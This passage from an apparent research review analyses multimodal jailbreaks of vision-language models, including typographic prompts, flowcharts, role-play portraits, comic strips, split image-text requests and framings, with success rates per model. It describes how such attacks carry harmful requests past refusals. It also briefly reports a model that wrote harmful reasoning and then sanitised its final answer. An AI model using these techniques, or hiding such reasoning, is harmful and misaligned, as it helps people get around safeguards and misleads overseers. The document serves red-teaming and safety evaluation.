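The five categories raise every average and mask most of the effect of written words. Without them, written words more than triple the ASR on both models. For illegal activity, LLaVA's rate rose from 22.68% with a generated picture to 79.38% with words. Adding a generated picture to the words made little difference, so the words seem to account for nearly all of the effect. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had almost the same averages as the smaller one.

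Part of the gap may come from models failing to work out what the generated picture was meant to convey, since a picture can only hint at a subject that a written keyword names. Ye and colleagues' figures show that words written in an image deliver a request better than a drawing does. But they didn't include the same requests as typed text, so the figures don't show whether words in an image get past refusals better than typed ones.

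### Did safety training cover only typed text?

Gong and colleagues think these attacks work because safety training covered typed text but not pictures. They describe the visual representations as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the language model's, meaning that the model understands a request written in an image but doesn't refuse it.

Comparisons of models' internal representations support this. A method called CMRM, which Ye and colleagues describe, runs many queries with and without an image and records the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer. For query i and layer l, it takes the difference:

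differenceᵢ = hₗ(text onlyᵢ) − hₗ(text and imageᵢ)

Here h is the list of numbers. CMRM finds the main direction these differences share and uses it to correct the model's numbers while it answers. The correction moves queries with images closer to where text-only queries would be and makes the answers safer. If refusals depend on the position these numbers give a request, an image can move the request away from the region that triggers a refusal.

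Another method, TGA, acts during training. The TGA paper reports that activations at certain layers are crucial for triggering a model's refusals, and that the activations for images and their captions differ too much at those layers. Training the model to bring them closer carried some of the language model's safety over to images. Results from both methods support the idea of a mismatch, but the methods deal with images in general, so neither isolates the effect of moving a typed sentence into an image.

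However, some evidence suggests that text-only training can carry over to images. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used only text to train the language model inside a VLM to unlearn harmful content, leaving the rest of the VLM unchanged. This protected the VLM against attacks through images better than unlearning with both text and images did. Unlearning may carry over because it changes what a model is able or inclined to write, whereas ordinary refusal training depends more on recognising the request.

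### The same request, typed and pictured

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 prompts, giving each prompt both as text and as an image of the same words, with the commercial services' separate safety filters turned off. The image rates below are each model's highest across twelve font sizes.

| Model | Typed | Written in an image |
|---|---|---|
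| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Typed prompts worked far better than prompts written in images on GPT-4o and Claude, and somewhat better on Mistral. On Qwen3-VL, typing made almost no difference. If images simply bypassed safety training, the numbers in the right-hand column would be higher.

However, the prompts favour typing because each one already contained a jailbreak designed for typed text, and 23% of them used strings computed with GCG. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of the GCG prompts when they were typed and 4.9% when they were written in an image. Writing a GCG string in an image may spoil it because the model no longer receives the tokens that the search adjusted. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GCG prompts worked equally well in both forms on Qwen3-VL. The comparison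 shows that writing a typed jailbreak in an image doesn't make it stronger, but it provides little evidence about plain requests.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) posed the same harmful goal as a typed request, as a task based on an image, and as a combination of the two, rather than using ready-made jailbreaks. GPT-5 gave a harmful answer in 6.2% of the typed cases and 5.5% of the image cases, and Gemini 2.5 did so in 36.4% and 26.5%. All 13 models that took both versions gave harmful answers less often to the image version.

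Some weaker models probably did well only because they didn't understand the image. The open model Show-o, for example, had a rate of 0% on the image version, but its average risk rating matches harmless answers, not refusals. Poor image understanding is unlikely to explain GPT-5's result. *UniSAFE* doesn't specifically test written words, but it gives no sign that presenting a request through an image is enough to get around the refusals of current commercial models. GPT-5 did worse, with a rate of 12.7%, when the harmful meaning depended on image and text together.

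Text-only safety training is still a good explanation for why FigStep worked on most open models in 2023. It explains much less about newer models, whose developers have had time to include images in safety training.

### Similarity between image and text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether a written prompt works better when a model represents its image much like the typed text. They used two embedding models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers that people can compare. With I for the image's list and T for the text's, the distance is:

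d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions of the two lists, so d² = 2 − 2 cos(I, T). A distance of 0 means the directions are identical, and a distance of about 1.41 means they are perpendicular. When the type grew from the smallest size to the largest, the distance on an embedding model called JinaCLIP fell from 1.265 to 1.090, so the cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

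The attacks succeeded more often as the distance fell. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and ASR ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. At the smallest size, ASR was 0.3% on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude, 15.0% on Mistral and 23.9% on Qwen3-VL. ASR rose sharply once the type was large enough to read, then levelled off.

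The correlation mostly reflects legibility. More than half of the fall in JinaCLIP's distance came after the ASR had levelled off, so greater similarity no longer helped once the models could read the words. Tilting the text cut the ASR on Mistral from 74.5% to 37.7%, while moderate blur left it at 73.5%, even though the blurred images were slightly further from the typed text. The distance also did not predict which kinds of prompt would succeed. GPTFuzz jailbreaks had the smallest average distance but never worked on GPT-4o as images, while TAP jailbreaks had a larger distance and worked 38.4% of the time.

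The result is compatible with CMRM and TGA, even though those methods made models safer by bringing images closer to text. A model has to read a request before it can answer or refuse it. Once it can read the words, its answer depends on whether its refusals extend to text in that form. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured similarity with separate embedding models, not inside the four target models, so their test is stronger evidence about reading than about refusing.

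### Has the weakness shrunk?

Plain typographic jailbreaks now work much less often on most models. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for FigStep of 0% on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open reasoning model. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports 15.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 17.5% on Kimi-VL and 28.0% on the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. All these rates are below the 82.5% average of 2023, but GLM's result shows some newer models remain vulnerable.

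Zhang and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded less than 20% of the time on both GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are higher than those for the older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the difference doesn't show that newer models have become more vulnerable, because Zhang and colleagues took their requests from *MM-SafetyBench*, which includes barely harmful categories.

More elaborate attacks still often succeed. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) prepared attacks on open models and tried 1,100 of each kind on six commercial models. Three of the methods write the harmful request in the image, either disguised, arranged as a flowchart or spread over many small pictures. BAP combines an optimised perturbation with a reworded typed request, and IDEATOR uses one VLM to write attacks on another.

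| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text (MML) | 76.0% | 84.6% | 56.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Flowchart (FC-Attack) | 61.0% | 71.4% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 37.0% |
| Many small pictures (CS-DJ) | 78.8% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| Perturbation and text (BAP) | 15.9% | 49.1% | 7.9% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 38.4% |
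| Written by a VLM (IDEATOR) | 30.5% | 37.8% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 26.1% | 52.6% |

Each of the three methods that use text in images beat both other methods on average across the six models. This supports the survey's view of readable content better than Zhang and colleagues' results did. But besides reading the text, the model also has to undo a disguise, follow a diagram or put scattered pieces together.

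The absolute rates call for some caution because an automated classifier judged the answers, and it could count a cautious reply as harmful if it contained some harmful material. Gallivanone and colleagues say that fully compliant answers are now rare and that readers should use the rates only to compare models. They also counted empty replies, which probably come from content filters, as failed attacks. The Claude models returned the most empty replies and the GPT models the fewest, which may explain part of the difference in their rates.

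Developers can apparently block one form of written attack without blocking the others. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the success rate of attacks using disguised text fell from 56.2% to 2.8%, while the rate for attacks using many small pictures only fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. The larger drop could come from safety training or from a filter that reads the image before the model answers. Gemini's protection against disguised text also varied by topic, with the attack working less than 1% of the time on privacy requests and 93% of the time on requests about intellectual property.

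## Reasoning, association and meaning split between image and text

Ye and colleagues expect attackers to exploit a model's ability to read words in an image, and also its logical reasoning, associative memory and multimodal integration. Each of these other skills could let a request reach the model in a form that its safety training did not cover. Most attacks that use them also write words in the image, which makes it harder to show that the skill itself makes the attack work.

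### Following a flowchart

Logical reasoning means working out something that the input doesn't state. Given a flowchart for baking bread, a model might add a missing step, such as heating the oven before the dough goes in. An attacker can draw a harmful task as a flowchart and type only a harmless request to explain it in detail. The typed message then contains nothing to refuse, and developers train models to explain diagrams well.

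Zou, Li and Chen (2024) tested this on seven models in *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak*. They made 70 flowcharts by hand, each for a harmful request from the widely used test set AdvBench, and used an image generator to draw charts for the same requests.

| Model | Hand-made flowcharts | Generated flowcharts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 17.1% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 84.3% | 10.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 80.0% | 27.1% |
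| GPT-4V | 70.0% | 28.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.1% | 12.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.1% | 12.9% |

The hand-made charts worked better, and Zou, Li and Chen think this is because they matched the requests more closely. But image generators of the time rarely produced legible writing, so the hand-made charts may have worked better mainly because the models could read the words in them. The study did not test the same words without the arrows, so it can't show whether reasoning about the diagram mattered.

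VLMs were not especially good at such reasoning in 2024. *FlowVQA* (2024) tested them with questions about flowcharts, including inverted ones, and found that the chart's direction biased both commercial and open models. GPT-4o's 92.8% therefore probably did not depend on careful reasoning about the charts.

In *FC-Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared flowcharts with typed text. They trained a language model to break harmless everyday tasks into steps, then used it to make flowcharts for 50 AdvBench requests. They made each chart in three layouts and counted a request as a success if any layout worked.

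| Model | Typed request | Typed request and steps | One-step flowchart | Full flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 86% | 94% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6% | 16% | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0% | 6% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

On the first four models, the same content worked far better as a flowchart than as typed text. The top-to-bottom layout alone succeeded on 68% to 84% of requests, so the extra attempts don't explain the difference. The attack also uses a system prompt that casts the model as a determined problem-solver, which may account for some of its success. Still, these results are stronger evidence than the typographic studies provide that moving a request into an image got past the refusals of many models from 2024.

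Reasoning seems to have contributed little. A one-step chart has almost no logic to follow, yet it did nearly as well as the full chart on three of the four most exposed models. Appearance mattered more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where putting the same chart content in a decorative font raised the success rate from 4% to 28%, or from 2 requests to 14.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also compared flowcharts with noise, which they optimised on LLaVA-1.5 using the method of Qi and colleagues and tested on all seven models. The noise succeeded on 2% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and between 16% and 40% with the three open models, far less often than the flowcharts. On GPT-4o it succeeded on 18%, less than the 30% for flowcharts in three layouts but more than the 8% for the top-to-bottom layout alone. Readable content therefore transferred much better than noise to the weakly defended models, but its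 advantage on the others is unclear.

Tests by Gallivanone and colleagues in 2026 showed that flowchart attacks still work on newer models. Attacks that split a request across many small pictures, which the model has to assemble, worked better than flowcharts on all six commercial models tested. The tests did not separate the effect of assembling the content from the effect of reading it.

### Recalling what goes with a character

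Associative memory usually means recalling one thing when given another, such as remembering a swimming pool when you smell chlorine. Ye and colleagues don't define the term in their list of future trends, and they appear to have swapped its citation with the one for logical reasoning. They cite Zou, Li and Chen's flowcharts for associative memory, although their survey earlier puts the flowcharts under "Logical Questioning".

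The intended example is then a role-play attack, which would rely on links between a pictured character and what the model has learned about people of that kind. Vision encoders do contain such links, including CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. A picture of a burglar may lead a model to answer as a burglar would, even though the picture contains no request.

In *Visual-RolePlay*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a language model invent a character with bad traits and an image generator draw it. They combined the portrait, a written description and the harmful request in one image, and told the target model to answer as the character. The image contains the full request, so the attack doesn't hide it. If association helps, it probably does so by making a harmful answer fit the role.

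Ma and colleagues also typed the same character description next to a blank image. They used two sets of harmful requests, RedTeam-2K and HarmBench.

| Model | RedTeam-2K, typed character | RedTeam-2K, pictured character | HarmBench, typed character | HarmBench, pictured character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 24.75% | 38.00% | 39.43% | 41.64% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.50% | 29.50% | 10.07% | 30.28% |
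| OmniLMM-12B | 28.25% | 28.50% | 27.44% | 31.55% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 27.50% | 28.25% | 37.54% | 34.38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | – | – | 27.13% | 37.85% |

The picture made a large difference on Qwen-VL-Chat and almost none on InternVL. Small gaps in this table mean little, since the same attack on OmniLMM scores 28.50% in one of the paper's experiments and 31.25% in another. So on several models, role-play accounts for most of the effect, whether the attacker presents the character in an image or in text.

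The character's appearance did matter when there was a picture. When Ma and colleagues replaced the portrait with one of a harmless person but kept the description of the bad character, the attack's success rate fell by 11 to 20 percentage points on the four open models. When they kept the portrait and removed the description, three of the four models complied almost as often as when they received both.

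This is the closest the paper comes to testing association, but it doesn't separate the effect of association from that of contradiction. A harmless face contradicts a description of a criminal, and that alone could make a model less likely to play the role. A better test would measure how strongly each model links a face with a trait, then check whether stronger links lead to more compliance. Ma and colleagues did not do this, and the survey's passage cites no other study for associative memory.

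Visual Role-Play also tested transfer between models. Ma and colleagues chose the character that worked best on LLaVA-1.6 and used it for every request in their test set. It succeeded 45.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and between 24.5% and 33.0% on three other models, which had complied with 5% to 19% of plain typed requests. One portrait therefore worked across requests and models. Schaeffer and colleagues could not achieve this with an optimised image, even when they used eight source models.

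### When only the combination is unsafe

Combining an image and text matters most when the two together mean something that neither means alone. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains and attaches a photo of their view. If the photo was taken from above a rail yard, the assistant can just answer. If it shows that the user is standing on the track, a good answer starts by telling them to get off. The question and a picture of a railway track are each harmless alone, so a filter that checks them separately would let both through.

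In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) gave this example to two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B. Both explained shutter speeds to the user on the track without mentioning the danger. The user's question was sincere, not an attack, and the models failed to connect it with the scene.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such cases. Its main set has 167 cases written by hand, covering dangers such as flying a kite near power lines. Commercial safety filters rated about 95% of the inputs as safe. GPT-4V did best of the 15 models tested, but answered safely in only 53.26% of cases, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. GPT-4V also often refused without giving useful advice, which counts as safe but would not tell the user with the kite why the place is dangerous.

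A model could do well on SIUO by refusing everything. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) addresses this with MSSBench, a set of 1,960 image–question pairs (the survey gives 1,820), half safe and half unsafe. *Think in Safety* (2025) found that the scoring marked some helpful answers about safe scenes as wrong because they included a reminder to be careful, and used human raters instead.

Barrios and Barrios found a more serious problem in the 1,200 MSSBench cases that involve a chat assistant. The safe pictures came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones came from the web and tended to be larger. A rule that labels as unsafe any image with a side longer than 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Barrios and Barrios made a corrected set of 88 scene pairs in which image size does not indicate which is unsafe, and ran seven commercial models on both sets.

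| Model or rule | All scenes | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 96.5% | 61.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 92.5% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
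| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 84.8% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 81.8% | 49.7% | 66.5% |

No model lost more than about three percentage points on the corrected set, so the models were probably judging the scenes rather than the image sizes. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 missed more than one in six of the unsafe scenes in the full set, and GPT-6 Luna missed half.

Some other benchmarks barely test whether a model combines image and text. On one, HoliSafe, seven of 14 open models separated safe from unsafe cases better when Barrios and Barrios removed the image. *MCBench* (2026) makes the task harder by adding a sound clip, so a model must combine an image, a sound and a written remark to judge whether a situation is safe.

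Even a model that combines image and text correctly may not use the result in its answer. Barrios and Barrios asked open models to label scenes as safe or unsafe and recorded the probability of each label. Qwen3.5-2B gave the "unsafe" label a probability of 26.9% for the scene with the person on the track and 8.5% for the view from above, but labelled both scenes safe. Across 600 pairs of scenes, it rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%.

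The difference was larger in ordinary conversation. With no instruction to think about safety, Qwen3.5-2B mentioned a risk in 55% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45% of those about safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so in about a quarter of its answers for each type of scene. All the open models in the study have fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Splitting a request on purpose

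An attacker can create inputs that look harmless until the model combines them. Ye and colleagues describe two such methods. HIMRD puts the harmful words in the image and the rest of the request in the typed message, then rewords the message repeatedly until the model complies. MML puts a disguised version of the request in the image and uses the typed message to ask the model to undo the disguise. In both cases, the typed message contains little that a filter for harmful text would flag.

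HIMRD fits multimodal integration well. The survey's example of integration is MML, but the survey attributes MML's success to the model's logic and its ability to read text in images. The survey's four skills overlap, and a single attack can depend on most of them.

The survey gives no success rates for either method, and MML's results on 2026 models vary widely. The *UniSAFE* results are more informative about integration, because GPT-5 gave harmful answers about twice as often when the harm depended on image and text together as when the request was typed.

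### Requests inside a story

A comic strip combines several of these skills, since the model has to read the speech bubbles, follow the plot and work out what comes next. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) placed requests inside simple three-panel comics and asked 20 models to continue the story. They used 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similarly sensitive topics, with up to five kinds of comic for each.

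In the table, "any comic" counts a harmful request as a success if at least one comic worked. The last column counts a harmless request as refused if the model refused it in at least one comic.

| Model | Harmful, typed | Harmful, best kind of comic | Harmful, any comic | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 78.5% | 92.0% | 11.0% |
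| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5% | 12.0% | 18.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 7.0% |

The comics worked much better than typed requests on five of the six models, even with only one kind of comic. On all six models, writing the request on an unrelated picture succeeded less often than typing it, so moving a request into an image did not by itself help the attacker.

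The story seems to matter more than the drawings. When Tan and colleagues told the same stories in text alone, much of the effect remained, and on some models the text worked as well as the comics or better. Each story also gives the model a role to play and a gap to fill, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the plot. Automated judges scored the answers, and people who checked a sample of the answers to harmful requests found that the judges had missed 18.3% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the harmless ones.

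### Are more capable models more exposed?

If these attacks rely on a model's skills, a more skilled model might be easier to attack. But a better model may also be better at recognising what the attacker wants. Both effects appear in a simple formula, which assumes that a model can't carry out a request it hasn't understood:

success rate = P( model understands the request ) × P( model complies, given that it understands )

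Suppose a weak model understands 20% of pictured requests and complies with 90% of those, so an attack succeeds 18% of the time. The attack succeeds 57% of the time against a stronger model that understands 95% of the requests and complies with 60% of those. If better safety training then cuts the stronger model's compliance to 10%, the success rate drops to 9.5%. A more capable model can therefore be more or less vulnerable than a weaker one, depending on how much its refusals also improve.

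Zou, Li and Chen suggest that flowcharts worked so well on GPT-4o and GPT-4V because these models understand images better. LLaVA-1.5's rate of 17.1% fits this explanation, but MiniCPM-V2, a small model, had a rate of 80.0%, higher than GPT-4V's. Zou, Li and Chen did not measure how well each model understood flowcharts, so the first term of the formula is unknown.

Tan and colleagues tested several families of models in two sizes, which makes for a better comparison. They report that larger models tend to be easier to attack with comics, but their combined success rates don't show this consistently:

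| Models compared | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 18.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking, 8B and 235B | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 72B | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct, 8B and 235B | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 397B | 86.0% | 78.0% |

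The success rate rises with model size in four pairs and falls in the other four, all of them Qwen models. Most of these differences are much smaller than the differences between companies. The comics succeeded on 90.5% of requests with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 39.0% with GPT-5.1. Both models can read a three-panel comic, so safety training is a more likely explanation for that gap than skill.

Flowchart attacks succeeded on 4% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025 and 67.5% with the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. These results are hard to compare because the two studies used different requests and judges. The later judge was lenient, so the true increase is probably smaller.

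Greater skill helps more clearly when nothing is disguised and the model only has to notice a danger. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* found that larger models were generally safer on SIUO. In Ye and colleagues' own test, the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B also did better, giving unsafe answers in 59.28% of cases compared with 78.44% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, though the two models differ in more than size. Janus-Pro-7B was an exception, because it was strong at understanding images for its time but gave unsafe answers in 84.43% of cases, the worst result of the 12 models. Ye and colleagues suspect that it had no specific safety training.

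Training a model to reason step by step does not reliably make it safer either. *Think in Safety* reports that safety alignment collapsed in multimodal reasoning models, many of which are open VLMs that developers trained further. In Tan and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded more often against the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL (91.5%) than against the standard version (86.0%), while the two small versions were about equal. In a few of the reasoning samples they read from a small Qwen model, the model noted that a request was harmful but still wrote harmful material in its reasoning, then cleaned up the final answer.

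From GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the success rate of the comics rose from 18.5% to 31.5% to 39.0%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 25% to 15% to 7%. The rise may have little to do with skill, because the later models may just refuse less often, whatever the comic asks for.

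## Which part of an attack does the work

Most published attacks change several things at once, so a high success rate doesn't show which change mattered. Suppose the homework tutor refuses when a student asks in plain words for a finished worksheet, but completes it when the student uploads a comic in which a teacher dictates the worksheet to a class. The comic put the request in an image, but also reworded it, added a story for the tutor to continue, and surrounded the words with drawings. Someone could attribute the success to the tutor's ability to follow the story when the new wording alone would have been enough.

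Ye and colleagues name a skill behind each attack without ruling out other explanations. Two 2026 studies provide better evidence because they changed some parts of an attack while keeping others fixed.

### Four attacks on five models

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a controlled study using 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT. They tested four families of attack: FigStep, MML's disguised text, CS-DJ's many small pictures, and VisCo, which builds an invented conversation around a generated scene. For comparison, they also typed each request alone and next to an unrelated photograph. They gave each request one try per model and used GPT-4o mini to score the answers.

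| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request typed alone | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Typed, with unrelated photograph | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML, mirrored text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| MML, encoded text | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
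| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

The models rarely complied with a plain request, and adding an unrelated photograph made little difference, so the presence of a picture alone doesn't weaken refusals much. Chen and colleagues conclude that the content of the attack images helps the attacks succeed. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the attacks also replace the typed request with a harmless message. A stricter control would present the attack's full wording as text, without the image.

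An attacker can send the same images to all five models without computing anything on those models, so the survey's table would mark all these attacks as transferable. But how well they transfer varies widely. MML with mirrored text succeeded at least 78% of the time on four models and 2% of the time on Claude, so its average of 69% would mislead anyone interested in Claude. CS-DJ has a lower average, 47%, but its success rate is more even across models and never falls below 28%.

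The type of disguise also mattered on some models. The two versions of MML did about equally well on GPT-4o and Gemma, but on Qwen and GLM the encoded text worked only half as often as the mirrored text. Qwen and GLM may be worse at decoding it. Poor decoding is a less convincing explanation for Claude, which resisted both disguises but was vulnerable to CS-DJ, another attack that depends on reading. Claude may have recognised the disguised requests and refused, or a filter may have blocked them, but the study doesn't establish which.

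These results support only a weak form of the prediction that readable content transfers well, because models that can all read the same image differ greatly in how often they comply.

### Changing one property of the picture

Chen and colleagues kept the harmful instruction identical and changed only the picture, to find out what in an image matters. They measured four properties of each image beforehand: how many smaller pictures it contained, how much fine detail it had, whether its parts were photographs or computer-generated, and its CLIP similarity to the request. They attributed a change in attack success rate (ASR) to one property only if no other measured property had changed. Otherwise, they recorded a joint effect.

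The rule is strict, but it can't account for unmeasured properties. Chen and colleagues also adopted it after collecting their data, so they recommend replicating the results before generalising from them.

Five of their 13 main statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the rule allowed them to attribute one of these five results to a single property. That test used CS-DJ images, in which nine scenes generated to match the request surround the written parts. The researchers swapped the scenes between requests, so each request appeared with scenes made for another. This left the amount of detail and the number of pictures unchanged. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with three tries per request, the swap lowered the average ASR from 23.2% to 11.3%.

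Most of the swapped scenes came from a different category of harm, which might have made the model more likely to refuse. When Chen and colleagues swapped scenes only within a category, the rate still fell by 8.9 percentage points. It is unclear whether a matching scene makes the model more likely to comply or a mismatched one makes it more likely to refuse. Harmless generated scenes could help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include them.

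The effect may also be specific to Qwen. None of the other four models showed a significant change. On a second set of 119 requests, Qwen's rate fell by only 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

A formatting detail was associated with a larger difference. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of CS-DJ that used the same pool of unrelated photographs. One put white padding around the photographs, and the other resized them to fill their squares. On Gemma, the padded version succeeded 60% of the time and the resized version 41%. Padding may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions also resampled the photographs differently and each request got only one try. Published attacks differ in many such details, which their developers rarely test separately.

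CS-DJ is based on the idea that a complex arrangement of pictures distracts the model from the harm in the request. Early tests by Chen and colleagues seemed to support this, but the researchers later found that only the twelve-picture version had included the written parts of the request, which the attack depends on. The attack's success rate against Gemma was 2.9% with one picture, 6.1% with four and 45.7% with twelve.

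They then built a new test in which the writing was always present and one, three or nine different pictures filled the space around it. Gemma's rates were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. Qwen's rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Varying the pictures more had no detectable effect. But the new images all had twelve squares, so the effect of the number of squares remains unknown.

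### Changing the wording as well

Chen and colleagues kept the instruction fixed, so they couldn't measure how much its wording matters. In *MMJailBench* (August 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues made wording one of four factors. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of accompanying picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, either typed or written in the image. They tested every combination on 16 models, which took 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

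The framing made a large difference even though the underlying request stayed the same:

| Framing | Average of 16 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 64.4% | 62.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Structure to fill in | 60.0% | 50.9% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Academic analysis | 57.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Computer code | 37.4% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Safety-minded rationale | 31.7% | 19.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
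| Assigned system role | 23.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A researcher who tested Claude with only the last framing would report an attack success rate of zero, while one who used the fill-in structure would report 32.1%. Many image attacks also include a story, a role or a form to complete, and these may account for some of the success that developers credit to the image.

Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation. Among the three presentation factors, it had the widest range on 15 of the 16 models. The exception was LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, where it mattered more whether the instruction was typed or written in the image. But the choice of request had a wider range than framing on 14 models. On Claude, for example, the easiest and hardest requests were 55.0 percentage points apart, compared with 32.1 points for the framings. This comparison somewhat favors the choice of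 request, since the extremes of 272 requests will tend to lie further apart than those of six framings.

Pictures had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, the attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time with no picture and between 43.2% and 47.7% of the time with a picture related to the task. Unrelated pictures again made little difference, as a blank image, random noise or a nature photograph raised the rate by at most 2.2 percentage points.

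Pictures of authorisation documents produced the largest increase, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models trust such signs of authority too readily. The full results only weakly support this idea. Averaged over the 16 models, the attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time with authorisation documents and 45.3% with pictures of danger. Gemini 3 Flash was least vulnerable when shown the documents.

The result most relevant to the survey's claim about reading is that instructions were less effective on average when written in an image. They succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when typed. Models sometimes misread the images, but excluding those cases only narrowed the gap to 42.3% against 50.9%. These framings resemble jailbreaks designed for typed text, though, so attacks designed around images could do better.

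The differences between models were larger than most of these effects. Average attack success ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.0%. Within the Qwen3-VL family, it was 19.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.0% on Qwen3-VL-Plus. GPT-5 judged its own answers, which could have made it look more resistant than it was. Human experts agreed closely with its ratings overall, but Wang and colleagues don't report that agreement separately for each model.

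### One try or many

Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If every try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An attack that succeeds on 41% of requests in five tries may therefore be no better than one that succeeds on 10% in a single try.

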